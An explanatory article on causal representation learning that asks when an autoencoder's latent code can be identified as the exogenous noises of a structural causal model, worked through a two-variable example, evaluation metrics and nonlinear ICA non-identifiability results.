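# Latent Codes as the Exogenous Noises of a Causal Model: When Can They Be Identified?

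## What are exogenous noises, latent codes and identifiability?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images or gene-expression readings, a small set of hidden quantities and the cause-and-effect relations among them. It combines structural causal models with autoencoders. A structural causal model computes each quantity from its direct causes and its own random input, called the exogenous noise. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and rebuilds the observation from that list. One proposal treats the entries of the code as the exogenous noises. Whether data can support this reading depends on whether the noises are identifiable, meaning that only one set of noises fits the data, or that all the sets that fit differ only in harmless ways.

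### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) over variables S₁, …, Sₙ has two parts, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it. One is a list of assignments, one per variable:

Sᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ are the parents of Sᵢ, its direct causes among the other variables; fᵢ is a deterministic function, often called the mechanism; and Uᵢ is the exogenous noise. The other part of the model is a joint probability distribution over the noises. All randomness enters through the noises, which cover both real chance in the process and unmeasured causes. The sign := means that the left side is computed from the right, so the assignment can't be rearranged to solve for a cause as an ordinary equation could be.

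Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. Most work assumes that this graph has no cycles and that the noises are jointly independent. Without cycles, one can generate data by sampling the noises and then computing the variables in order, causes before effects. Independence rules out hidden common causes, because an unmeasured quantity that influenced two variables would be part of both their noises and make them dependent.

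Under the two assumptions the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism, the causal factorization:

P(S₁, …, Sₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Sᵢ | PAᵢ)

The rules of probability allow many other ways to split the same distribution into factors, but those factors do not correspond to mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, since physics fixes it. If one instead splits the data into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, both factors differ between the countries.

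A model with two variables is small enough to work through by hand:

S₁ := U₁
S₂ := 2S₁ + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The graph has a single arrow, from S₁ to S₂. If U = (1, −0.5), then S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Although the noises are independent, S₁ and S₂ are strongly correlated because U₁ affects both. Their covariance is 2 and the variance of S₂ is 4 + 1 = 5, so their correlation is 2/√5, about 0.89. Schölkopf and colleagues liken independent noises to separate pieces of gossip that spread through a social network and get mixed up on the way.

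### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its parents. The simplest kind sets the variable to a constant, written do(S₁ = 0), but the new value may also be random as long as it does not depend on the parents. An imperfect (or soft) intervention changes the function or the noise and may keep the parents. Moran and Aragam (2025) use "perfect" in this sense in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, whereas Schölkopf and colleagues use it only for interventions that set a variable to a constant.

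In the two-variable model, replacing the second assignment with S₂ := V, where V is a fresh standard normal draw, is a perfect intervention, and the correlation between S₁ and S₂ drops to zero. Replacing it with S₂ := 0.5S₁ + U₂ is an imperfect intervention because it keeps the arrow from S₁ to S₂, and the correlation falls to about 0.45. Neither change affects S₁, because S₂ is not a cause of S₁.

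Forcing a value is different from observing it. Observing that S₂ = 0 means S₁ was probably close to 0 as well, and reduces the variance of S₁ from 1 to 0.2. Forcing S₂ to 0 leaves the variance of S₁ at 1.

A counterfactual describes what a particular observed case would have looked like if something had been different. We compute it from an SCM in three steps. Suppose the observed case is S = (1, 1.5), and we want to know what it would have been under do(S₁ = 0).

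1. Infer the noise. The first assignment gives U₁ = 1, and the second gives U₂ = 1.5 − 2 × 1 = −0.5.
2. Change the mechanism. S₁ := 0 replaces S₁ := U₁.
3. Recompute with the inferred noise. S₂ = 2 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The counterfactual is S = (0, −0.5), a single point. The same intervention on a new case, about which nothing is known yet, gives S₂ = U₂, which could be any draw from a standard normal. The noise inferred in the first step makes the difference, since it holds everything about the case that the causes do not explain. (Here the observation pins the noise down exactly. Where several noise values fit, the first step yields a probability distribution over them.)

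Counterfactuals require a more detailed model than interventions do. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that different pairs of function and noise can produce the same conditional distribution, so the graph and the distributions together may not determine the counterfactual. An experiment cannot test it directly either, because the same case cannot be run twice. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that some critics regard counterfactuals as unscientific for this reason, though people reason with them from early childhood.

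### Autoencoders

So far we have assumed that the causal variables S are measured, but image data contain only pixels, and an intervention on a single pixel rarely means anything. Causal representation learning therefore supposes that an unknown mixing function g turns the causal variables into the observation, X = g(S), and that the learner has only X.

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps an observation to a code, c = enc(X), which usually has far fewer entries than X. The decoder maps the code back to a reconstruction, dec(c). Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the reconstruction error, typically the average of ‖X − dec(enc(X))‖² over the data. Because the code is too short to copy the input, it ends up holding the information that helps most in reconstructing the input.

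The variational autoencoder puts this on a probabilistic footing. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the code instead of a single value, and its decoder defines a distribution over observations given the code. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

E log p(X | c) − KL( q(c | X) ‖ p(c) )

The first term is an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q, and it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It penalizes encoder outputs that differ from a fixed prior p(c). That prior is usually a set of independent standard normals, which is also the distribution of (U₁, U₂) in the two-variable model.

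Good reconstruction is weak evidence about what each entry of a code represents. If a decoder can reconstruct X well from c, another can do so from any invertible transformation of c, by first undoing the transformation.

### Identifiability

The formal definition is short. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, take a model to be a family of distributions P(x; θ), one for each value of the parameter θ, and call it identifiable if the map from parameters to distributions is injective:

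P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for all x ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂

A model is identifiable if two different parameter values never generate the same distribution of data. This depends on the model and not on the method used to fit it, so if a model is not identifiable, a larger dataset or a better optimizer will not help.

Their example is a biased coin. In one model, the parameter is the probability of heads. Enough tosses reveal that probability, so the model is identifiable. In the other model, a computer simulates each toss by drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if z is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on μ/σ. Setting μ = 1 and σ = 2 gives the same probability of heads, about 0.69, as setting μ = 3 and σ = 6, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

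The tosses of the second coin still determine the ratio. We can therefore treat parameter values with the same ratio as equivalent, written θ₁ ~ θ₂. The model is identifiable up to this equivalence, because equal distributions imply equivalent parameters. This is enough to find the probability of heads, but it leaves μ almost entirely undetermined.

For latent codes the parameters of interest are the hidden factors (the noises or the causal variables, depending on the target) and the function that turns them into data. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list three standard classes of maps from the true factors to the code:

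- Permutation and rescaling. The code contains each factor once, in any order, multiplied by a nonzero constant.
- Permutation and elementwise functions. The code again has one entry per factor, but a separate invertible function may bend each of them.
- Affine maps. The code is Az + b, where z is the vector of factors, A an invertible matrix and b a constant vector, so every entry may mix all the factors.

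In the two-variable model, the code (−3U₂, 2U₁) recovers the noises up to permutation and rescaling, and (U₂³, U₁) recovers them up to permutation and an elementwise function. The causal variables, (U₁, 2U₁ + U₂), recover the noises only up to an affine map. A theorem that guarantees the noises only up to an affine map therefore leaves open whether a code in this model contains the noises or the causal variables. A guarantee up to permutation and elementwise functions rules out the causal variables. Moran and Aragam call a code disentangled when it recovers its target up to permutation and elementwise functions.

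Recovering the variables and recovering the arrows between them are also separate tasks. Moran and Aragam call the first statistical identifiability and the second causal identifiability. In this example, even someone who observes S₁ and S₂ directly cannot determine the arrow's direction from their joint distribution. Let V₁ and V₂ be independent standard normals, and set S₂ := √5 V₂ and S₁ := 0.4S₂ + √0.2 V₁. This reversed model has the same variances and covariance as the original, and hence the same joint normal distribution. The two models differ only under intervention. Forcing S₂ to 0 leaves S₁ with variance 1 in the original model and 0.2 in the reversed one.

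### Scoring a code against a known truth

Identifiability theorems concern what unlimited data could determine. Researchers test what a trained network has learned by simulating data from known factors, training on X alone, and comparing the resulting code with the factors. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and on nonlinear independent component analysis, which recovers independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. The mean correlation coefficient was the main score in 25 of them.

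The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different entry of the code to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. A perfect match up to permutation and rescaling scores 1. The score depends on which variables are treated as the true factors. Suppose a code equals the noises (U₁, U₂) exactly. It scores 1 against the noises but about 0.72 against the causal variables, because the two correlations with the causal variables are 1 and 1/√5.

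The main weakness of the MCC is that correlated factors inflate it. Joshi and colleagues derive a formula for a code in which each entry is one factor plus a fraction of another. For two factors and a fraction of one half, the formula gives an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, though the code is equally mixed in both cases. This is a serious problem for causal variables, which are usually correlated. Small samples also inflate the score. A code of random numbers unrelated to the factors scored 0.83 when it had half as many entries as there were samples.

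When the ground truth is unknown, one can still compute the MCC between the codes from two training runs with different random initializations, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. High agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but it could still be wrong.

A common alternative is R², the share of the variance in a factor that a regression on the code explains. It measures how well the code predicts the factor, but a code can predict a factor without isolating it. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a representation to capture just one of three causally related variables. It predicted that variable with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, only because they were related to the first.

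DCI disentanglement (one of three scores, with completeness and informativeness) measures whether each entry of the code matters for predicting only one factor, using a predictor trained for each factor. Joshi and colleagues prove that with independent factors and enough data, the disentanglement score tends to 1 even if the encoder drops some factors, provided that the code keeps the remaining ones separate.

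For each factor, the mutual information gap measures how much more information the most informative entry of the code carries about that factor than the second most informative entry does. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, the gap stayed below 1 even when the factors were independent and the code was perfect, so intermediate values are hard to interpret.

The usual score for a learned graph is the structural Hamming distance, the number of variable pairs whose edge is missing, extra or reversed. It counts every mistake equally, even though some matter more than others for predicting the effects of interventions. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, compare two estimates of a five-variable graph, each with one wrong edge and so a distance of 1. The estimate with an extra edge still gives the right effect for every intervention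 on one variable, but the estimate with a reversed edge gets 8 of the 20 cause-and-effect pairs wrong. When the variables are themselves learned codes, they need to be checked as well as the graph, because Yao and colleagues obtained a distance of zero from representations that still mixed the causal variables.

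## Why read a latent code as noises rather than as causal variables?

Most methods for disentangling a latent code push its entries towards statistical independence. The variational autoencoder does this through its prior, and several later variants add a penalty on dependence. But causal variables are usually dependent, like S₁ and S₂ in the two-variable model, and only the noises are independent. Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore let the code represent the noises in *Structure by Architecture* (2020). The idea goes back to Schölkopf's *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), and Schölkopf and colleagues returned to it in 2021.

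Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested what happens when a method requires independent codes for dependent factors. They altered image datasets so that two factors, such as object size and viewing angle, were correlated, and trained 4,260 models in all. Among 180 models trained on images of simple 3D shapes in which size and angle were strongly correlated, even the one with the best DCI disentanglement score mixed the two factors in two entries of its code.

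They also prove that better training would not help, because if the prior is independent and the true factors are not, a model can match the data distribution only with an entangled code. In the two-variable model, suppose the code's two entries stood for S₁ and S₂, and the prior drew them independently. The decoder would then regularly produce cases such as S₁ = 1.5 with S₂ = −2. Each value is unremarkable alone, but together they require U₂ = −5, which practically never occurs in the data. According to *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), no encoder can put correlated factors into independent parts of a code, even with full supervision.

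Leeb and colleagues keep the code independent and have it represent the noises instead of the causal variables. Others keep the causal variables as the target and give up independence. Träuble and colleagues, for example, want a model that can vary a person's foot length and body height separately, although the two are correlated in any real population. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, go further and count the noise code as a failure. They consider an effect of the form S₂ = h(S₁) + U₂ and an encoder that outputs S₁ and S₂ − h(S₁), which equals U₂. These outputs are independent, and in their view this erases the causal structure. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call the same code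 a "spurious ICA solution", although they grant that one might consider the noises an equally valid representation. Whether to recover the noises or the causal variables depends on what the code is for.

### From observation to noises and back

The proposal chains three functions together:

1. An encoder q maps the observation X, which has d entries, to a code U with n entries, where n is much smaller than d.
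2. A function f computes the causal variables S from U, using the assignments of an SCM.
3. A decoder p maps S back to an observation.

Training makes p(f(q(X))) as close to X as possible on the data. Leeb and colleagues explain how the middle step, f, works. It first computes the variables without parents, which depend only on their own noises, and then computes each remaining variable once its parents have values. This procedure always finishes because the graph has no cycles. There may be several valid orders, but they all give the same S. In a neural network, the causal order corresponds to depth, and the noises of later variables enter at later layers.

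The encoder maps pixels back to whatever produced them, against the causal direction, while f and p follow that direction. *Causality for Machine Learning* points out that this setup closely fits existing generative models, because a variational autoencoder also treats randomness as an input to an otherwise deterministic network.

Anyone who knows the causal graph can structure f to match it. Usually the graph is unknown, and f and p merge into a single decoder, p̃ = p ∘ f, with the graph as an unspecified part. The result looks like an ordinary autoencoder, with no layer marked as S. Leeb and colleagues constrain the decoder so that separate parts of the code enter at successive layers, but they warn that without supervision or side information the learned SCM may not match the true one. Other models keep the SCM as an explicit component. The model in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations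 via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) learns the noises as an intermediate code and computes the causal variables from them.

According to *Causality for Machine Learning*, a model that reconstructs images well is causal only if its noises are also independent and its mechanisms can be changed separately. One way to check this is hybridization, which replaces some entries of an image's code with the corresponding entries from another image's code. The decoder should still produce a valid image, and a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, can be used to check whether it does.

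Hybridization suits noises much better than causal variables. Suppose one case has U = (1, −0.5) and S = (1, 1.5), and another has U = (−2, 0) and S = (−2, −4). Combining the first noise of the first case with the second noise of the second gives U = (1, 0) and hence S = (1, 2), an ordinary case. Combining the causal variables likewise gives S = (1, −4), which requires U₂ = −6, six standard deviations from its mean.

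### The reduced form

Substituting the first assignment of the two-variable model into the second removes S₁ from the right-hand side:

S₁ = U₁
S₂ = 2U₁ + U₂

This is the reduced form, S = f_RF(U), which every SCM without cycles has. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) shows this by induction. When the variables are numbered in causal order, the first depends only on U₁. If each of the first k variables is a function of the first k noises, then variable k + 1 is a function of the first k + 1 noises, because it depends on some of those earlier variables and on its own noise.

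Therefore, no variable depends on the noise of a later one. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian of f_RF is the derivative of Sᵢ with respect to Uⱼ, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. In the two-variable model, the rows are (1, 0) and (2, 1).

The reduced form makes it hard to tell direct effects from indirect ones. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) adds a third variable to the same model, S₃ := 3S₂ + U₃, which becomes S₃ = 6U₁ + 3U₂ + U₃ after substitution. In the SCM, S₁ influences S₃ only through S₂, but in the reduced form U₁ appears to act on S₃ directly, which Javaloy and colleagues call a shortcut. The inverse function gives U₃ = S₃ − 3S₂, which correctly omits S₁, so someone who has both the noises and the causal variables can still read off the graph.

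An autoencoder has only X. Combining X = g(S) with the reduced form gives

X = g(f_RF(U))

which is a problem of nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) with the noises as the sources. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call it a structured version, because one also wants to recover S at the intermediate stage. When the causal variables are themselves the observations, the structure is a real constraint. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) defines an SCM as an ICA model whose Jacobian becomes triangular after some reordering of the variables, and this condition is equivalent to a graph without cycles.

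With an unknown g the constraint loses its force. Suppose we somehow had the exact noises of the two-variable model. Pick any number a and define S′ = (U₁, aU₁ + U₂). A mixing function that first subtracts aS′₁ from the second entry, then adds 2S′₁ and finally applies g will produce exactly the same X. The data therefore fit an effect of any size, including a = 0, where the graph has no arrow at all. *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* (2022) reaches the general conclusion that assumptions strong enough to identify the noises are still not enough to identify the causal variables. (Finding the noises is hard enough, since independence alone does not determine them.)

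Ordinary disentanglement is the case of a graph without edges. If no variable has parents, then Sᵢ = fᵢ(Uᵢ), the causal variables are independent, and the Jacobian of f_RF is diagonal. The two readings then coincide, because the noises and causal variables differ only by elementwise functions, and identifiability results usually allow that ambiguity. Träuble and colleagues note that the most popular test datasets, such as dSprites and Shapes3D, have perfectly independent factors. A high score on these datasets therefore doesn't support one reading over the other.

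### What changing an entry does

The readings differ once the graph has edges. The table compares them in the two-variable model with U = (1, −0.5) and S = (1, 1.5). Its last row shows the result of the perfect intervention S₂ := V from the previous section, with the encoder unchanged.

| | Code as noises | Code as causal variables |
|---|---|---|
| Code for this case | (1, −0.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| Second entry | the part of S₂ that S₁ leaves unexplained | S₂ itself |
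| Correlation between entries | 0 | 0.89 |
| Lower the first entry by 1 | S = (0, −0.5) | S = (0, 1.5) |
| Set the second entry to 0 | S = (1, 2) | S = (1, 0) |
| Correlation between entries after S₂ := V | −0.89 | 0 |

Lowering U₁ by 1 changes S₂ by 2, because the decoder contains the mechanism that links them. Since S₁ has no parents, the result is also the counterfactual for do(S₁ = 0) found earlier. If the code is instead made of causal variables, lowering S₁ leaves S₂ unchanged, which amounts to intervening on both variables at once. Such a model also needs the learned mechanisms to compute the effect on S₂.

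For S₂ the advantage is reversed. With a code of causal variables, one carries out do(S₂ = 0) by setting the entry for S₂ to zero. A code of noises has no such entry, so one has to find the value of U₂ that makes S₂ zero. That value is −2S₁, which is −2 in this case, where S₁ = 1, and would be 4 if S₁ were −2. Computing it requires both S₁ and the mechanism, which is not explicit in the merged decoder. Javaloy and colleagues do carry out interventions by restricting the noises in this way, but their causal variables are measured.

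The same intervention across a whole population requires U₂ = −2U₁ in every case, which makes the noises dependent. Changing the distribution of U₂ alone cannot achieve this. Doubling the standard deviation of U₂, for example, makes S₂ more variable, but S₂ still depends on S₁, so the intervention is imperfect. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen therefore describe the reduced form as strictly less informative than the SCM. It gives the same distribution of S, but it naturally supports only changes to the noises.

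This also limits what we can learn from data. von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that if the available interventions replace only noises and keep the mechanisms, a model with independent codes and an empty graph should fit as well as the true one. A perfect intervention can separate the two models, as the last row of the table shows. With S₂ := V, the second entry of the old encoder's output is V − 2S₁, which is strongly correlated with the first entry, while the causal variables become independent.

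Von Kügelgen and colleagues define causal variables as those that interventions act on. In Moran and Aragam's biological motivation, a single latent variable represents a gene program, a set of genes that may be treated as a unit. A researcher who wants to switch the program off needs a code for its activity, and a code for only the activity that remains after subtracting the influence of other programs is much less convenient.

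A noise is also harder to name than a causal variable. S₂ = 1.5 always describes the same state, but the corresponding U₂ is −0.5 if S₁ = 1 and 3.5 if S₁ = −1. If height affects foot length, the noise of foot length measures how large someone's feet are for their height, which one cannot tell from the feet alone. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (2024) obtains noises in this way, by regressing latent variables on those upstream and keeping the residuals.

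Sometimes a variable's causes leave hardly any residual. Ong and colleagues use images of a pendulum in which the pendulum's angle and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. If the angle and the light determine the shadow completely, its noises are constant and a noise code needs no entries for it, although someone studying the image might well want them.

Reading the code as noises makes generation and counterfactuals simple. We can generate new cases by drawing each entry of the code separately. A counterfactual keeps the noises of the observed case, so the encoder already does the first of the three steps in computing one, which is inferring the noise.

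### Independent noises and independent mechanisms

So far, "independent" has meant that knowing U₁ in a given case doesn't help predict U₂ in that case. The principle of independent causal mechanisms applies the word to the mechanisms, which are the conditional distributions P(Sᵢ | PAᵢ). These stay the same from case to case, so they cannot be correlated in the usual sense. For Schölkopf and colleagues, their independence means that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about another.

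Causal variables such as S₁ and S₂ can be dependent even if all the mechanisms are independent. Independent noises also do not guarantee independent mechanisms in this wider sense. If the third assignment of the earlier example is changed to S₃ := −6S₁ + 3S₂ + U₃, the direct effect of S₁ on S₃ is −6 and the indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6, so they cancel and S₃ does not vary with S₁. The noises are still independent, but the cancellation requires one coefficient to be exactly minus the product of the other two, which would be a strange coincidence if the mechanisms were unrelated.

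Schölkopf and colleagues make "no information" precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Two mechanisms are independent if the shortest description of one does not help shorten the description of the other. They regard independence of the noises as a special case of the principle, because each noise supplies the uncertainty in its own mechanism.

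From the first condition they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorization. Suppose the variance of U₁ in the two-variable model rises from 1 to 4. P(S₁) changes, but P(S₂ | S₁) does not. In the reverse factorization, both factors change, because the variance of S₂ goes from 5 to 17 and the slope of S₁ on S₂ goes from 0.40 to 0.47. A learner with the causal factorization has to update only one factor, whereas *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out that a non-causal factorization requires refitting the whole model.

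Let S₁ = U₁ and S₂ = 2S₁ + U₂, where the noises U₁ and U₂ are independent and have equal variance. If the distribution of U₁ shifts, only one entry of a noise code changes, whereas both entries of a code of causal variables change. A change in a mechanism is harder to handle because it can make the entries of the noise code dependent. If the coefficient 2 becomes 3, the old encoder still outputs S₂ − 2S₁ as its second entry, which now equals U₁ + U₂ and has a correlation of 0.71 with the first entry. This dependence shows that the encoder is out of date, but only the second entry needs correcting.

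The hypothesis is an empirical claim, and its terms "small" and "usually" are imprecise. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many real shifts are dense, meaning they arise from numerous small, random changes in the population and the environment. They discuss empirical evidence for such shifts and apply their framework to several real-world datasets. I don't think this refutes the hypothesis for a deliberate experiment on one variable, but it makes sparsity a risky default assumption for data that merely come from different places or years.

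### When a common cause is missing

If the model omits a common cause, its noises become dependent, and the case for reading independent codes as noises fails. Schölkopf and colleagues argue the converse, that dependent noises mean the model is incomplete. Their argument uses Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that if two quantities are dependent, a common cause (possibly one of the two) explains the dependence.

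Foot length and height are a likely example. Träuble and colleagues mention age and sex as possible common causes, and a dataset of photographs may record neither. To see the effect, let T be a common cause, and let T, W₁ and W₂ be independent standard normals:

S₁ := T + W₁
S₂ := 2S₁ + T + W₂

If a model omits T, T becomes part of the noises, U₁ = T + W₁ and U₂ = T + W₂, which then have a correlation of 0.5. In general, dependence between the noises adds dependence between the variables beyond what the mechanisms account for (*Causality in the human niche*, 2025).

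If an autoencoder's latent entries must be independent, it can output U₁ and U₂ − 0.5U₁, but not these noises themselves. The second entry equals S₂ − 2.5S₁, so the implied mechanism is S₂ := 2.5S₁ plus noise. The model therefore predicts that forcing S₁ down by 1 lowers S₂ by 2.5, when it actually lowers S₂ by 2.

Omitting a variable makes the noises dependent when that variable affects two or more of those that remain. If it affects only one, it becomes part of that one's noise, and the noises stay independent. Leaving S₂ out of the chain from S₁ to S₃ also keeps the noises independent, because S₃ = 6S₁ + 3U₂ + U₃ and the combined noise 3U₂ + U₃ is independent of U₁.

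Adding T to the code solves the problem only if the observation X contains enough information about T. If X depends on S₁ and S₂ alone, no encoder can recover the three values T, W₁ and W₂ from those two numbers. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that the noises will generally be dependent when a model covers only some of the causal variables, and expect that their decoder's layered design may still be a sensible bias. But that design cannot correct the error in this example, because a model with the coefficient 2.5 and independent noises generates the same distribution of S₁ and S₂ as the true model.

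## Why does independence alone not single out the true noises?

A learner that sees only X = g(f_RF(U)) faces two problems. It cannot determine the noises from the data, because many other sets of independent variables can generate the same distribution of X. Even if it were given the true noises, it could not tell from the data where the mechanisms f_RF end and the mixing function g begins. The first problem is the main concern when the code is read as the noises, but recovering the causal variables requires solving both.

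### Rotating Gaussian noises

In the two-variable model the noises are independent standard normals. Suppose we rotate every pair (U₁, U₂) clockwise by 45 degrees:

R₁ = (U₁ + U₂)/√2
R₂ = (U₂ − U₁)/√2

The rotation takes U = (1, −0.5) to R = (0.354, −1.061). Each new variable mixes both noises equally, yet R₁ and R₂ are again independent standard normals. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which implies independence because they are jointly normal. Geometrically, the joint density of independent standard normals depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

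A decoder can compensate for the rotation. Solving for the noises and substituting them into the reduced form gives

S₁ = 0.707R₁ − 0.707R₂
S₂ = 2.121R₁ − 0.707R₂

For this case the result is again S = (1, 1.5), and so the same X. An autoencoder with the code R therefore reconstructs the data just as well as one with the code U, and the two codes have the same distribution. But changing a single entry has different effects in the two codes. Lowering U₁ by 1 gives S = (0, −0.5), the counterfactual for do(S₁ = 0), but lowering R₁ by 1 gives S = (0.293, −0.621), which no intervention on a single variable would produce in this case.

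Factor analysis, a statistical method that explains measurements by a few Gaussian factors, has the same problem. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders have it too, because they give the code a Gaussian prior.

If the mixing is linear, independence can single out non-Gaussian noises. For example, two independent uniform noises fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where one coordinate takes its largest value, the other must be in the middle of its range. The rotated variables are therefore detectably dependent. Linear ICA identifies the sources up to permutation and rescaling as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

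A nonlinear decoder takes this help away. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a way to rotate noises with any smooth distribution:

1. Pass each noise through its own cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below the one observed. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns the uniform values into standard normal ones.
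3. Rotate.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

In symbols, the whole map is F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ Q ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F, where F applies the noises' own distribution functions, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Q is the rotation. For uniform noises with the values (0.9, 0.5), step 1 changes nothing, step 2 gives (1.28, 0), the 45-degree rotation gives (0.906, −0.906), and step 4 gives (0.82, 0.18). Across the whole population, the new pairs still fill the square evenly, so the test that detected the diamond can't detect this change.

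### Building independent variables from any data

Unlike the rotation, which starts from the true noises, an older construction needs only the distribution of the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit it to Darmois, who published it in 1952. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their longer 1999 paper slightly generalized Darmois's construction.

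The construction goes through the variables one at a time and replaces each by its conditional distribution function, given the variables before it:

yᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

yᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever values the earlier variables take, so it is independent of them. An elementwise function can then give each yᵢ any other continuous distribution, including one that matches a Gaussian prior.

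Suppose for a moment that we observe S₁ and S₂ directly. If we take them in causal order, S₁ is standard normal, and S₂ given S₁ is normal with mean 2S₁ and variance 1. The construction therefore gives Φ(S₁) = Φ(U₁) and Φ(S₂ − 2S₁) = Φ(U₂), which are the true noises up to elementwise functions. In reverse order, S₂ has variance 5, and S₁ given S₂ has mean 0.4S₂ and variance 0.2. After conversion to standard normals the output is

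S₂/√5 = (2U₁ + U₂)/√5
(S₁ − 0.4S₂)/√0.2 = (U₁ − 2U₂)/√5

These two variables are also independent, but each mixes both true noises. They are the noises V₂ and V₁ of the reversed model in the first section, which has the same joint distribution as the true model but the opposite arrow. Independence alone does not rule out this solution, though someone who knows the causal order can discard it.

The problem is worse for images, because pixels have no causal order. The construction can be applied to the entries of any code that keeps all the information in X, in any order, and each order gives a different independent code. Since the construction can start from any variable, any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only test. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case". Even the brightness of one pixel would qualify,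 because the construction supplies other variables that are independent of it and, together with it, keep all the information in X.

Gresele and colleagues note that the construction also works when the true sources are dependent, so an independent code is no evidence that the true noises are independent. In the earlier example with an omitted common cause, the construction gives the independent pair U₁ and U₂ − 0.5U₁, apart from elementwise functions, although the noises U₁ and U₂ are correlated. Testing the code for independence will therefore not reveal that a common cause is missing.

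Adding the wider principle of independent mechanisms from the previous section does not exclude the wrong codes, at least in the version that Gresele and colleagues examine. This version forbids fine-tuning between the distribution of the sources and the function that mixes them. It requires zero covariance between the density of the sources and the logarithm of the factor by which the function locally stretches volume. Darmois's construction outputs uniform variables, whose density is constant and so has zero covariance with anything. Its solutions therefore always satisfy the condition. The condition was designed for problems where one observes the cause and its distribution carries information, which a learned source distribution need not do.

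### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned the rotation argument into a theorem about disentanglement. Let z consist of two or more independent variables with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
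- every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

The proof uses the four steps above, with a matrix Q in step 3 that has no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues choose a number α between 0 and 0.5 and form Q = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is the vector of length 1 whose first entry is √α and whose other entries all equal √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), for d variables. This Q is a reflection, which preserves distances as a rotation does. With d = 2 and α = 0.1, the rows of Q are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), and our case U = (1, −0.5) becomes (1.1, −0.2). The other steps act on each entry separately, so by the chain rule each derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the corresponding entry of Q times nonzero factors. Each α gives a different f, so the family is infinite.

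This makes unsupervised disentanglement impossible in general. Suppose a method recovers the factors z perfectly from observations of X. A second model could have factors f(z) and a mixing function that applies the inverse of f, then the original mixing function. X has the same distribution in both models, so the method returns the same code in both, but in the second model every entry of that code mixes all the factors. No method that uses only the distribution of X can therefore succeed in both models, however much data it has.

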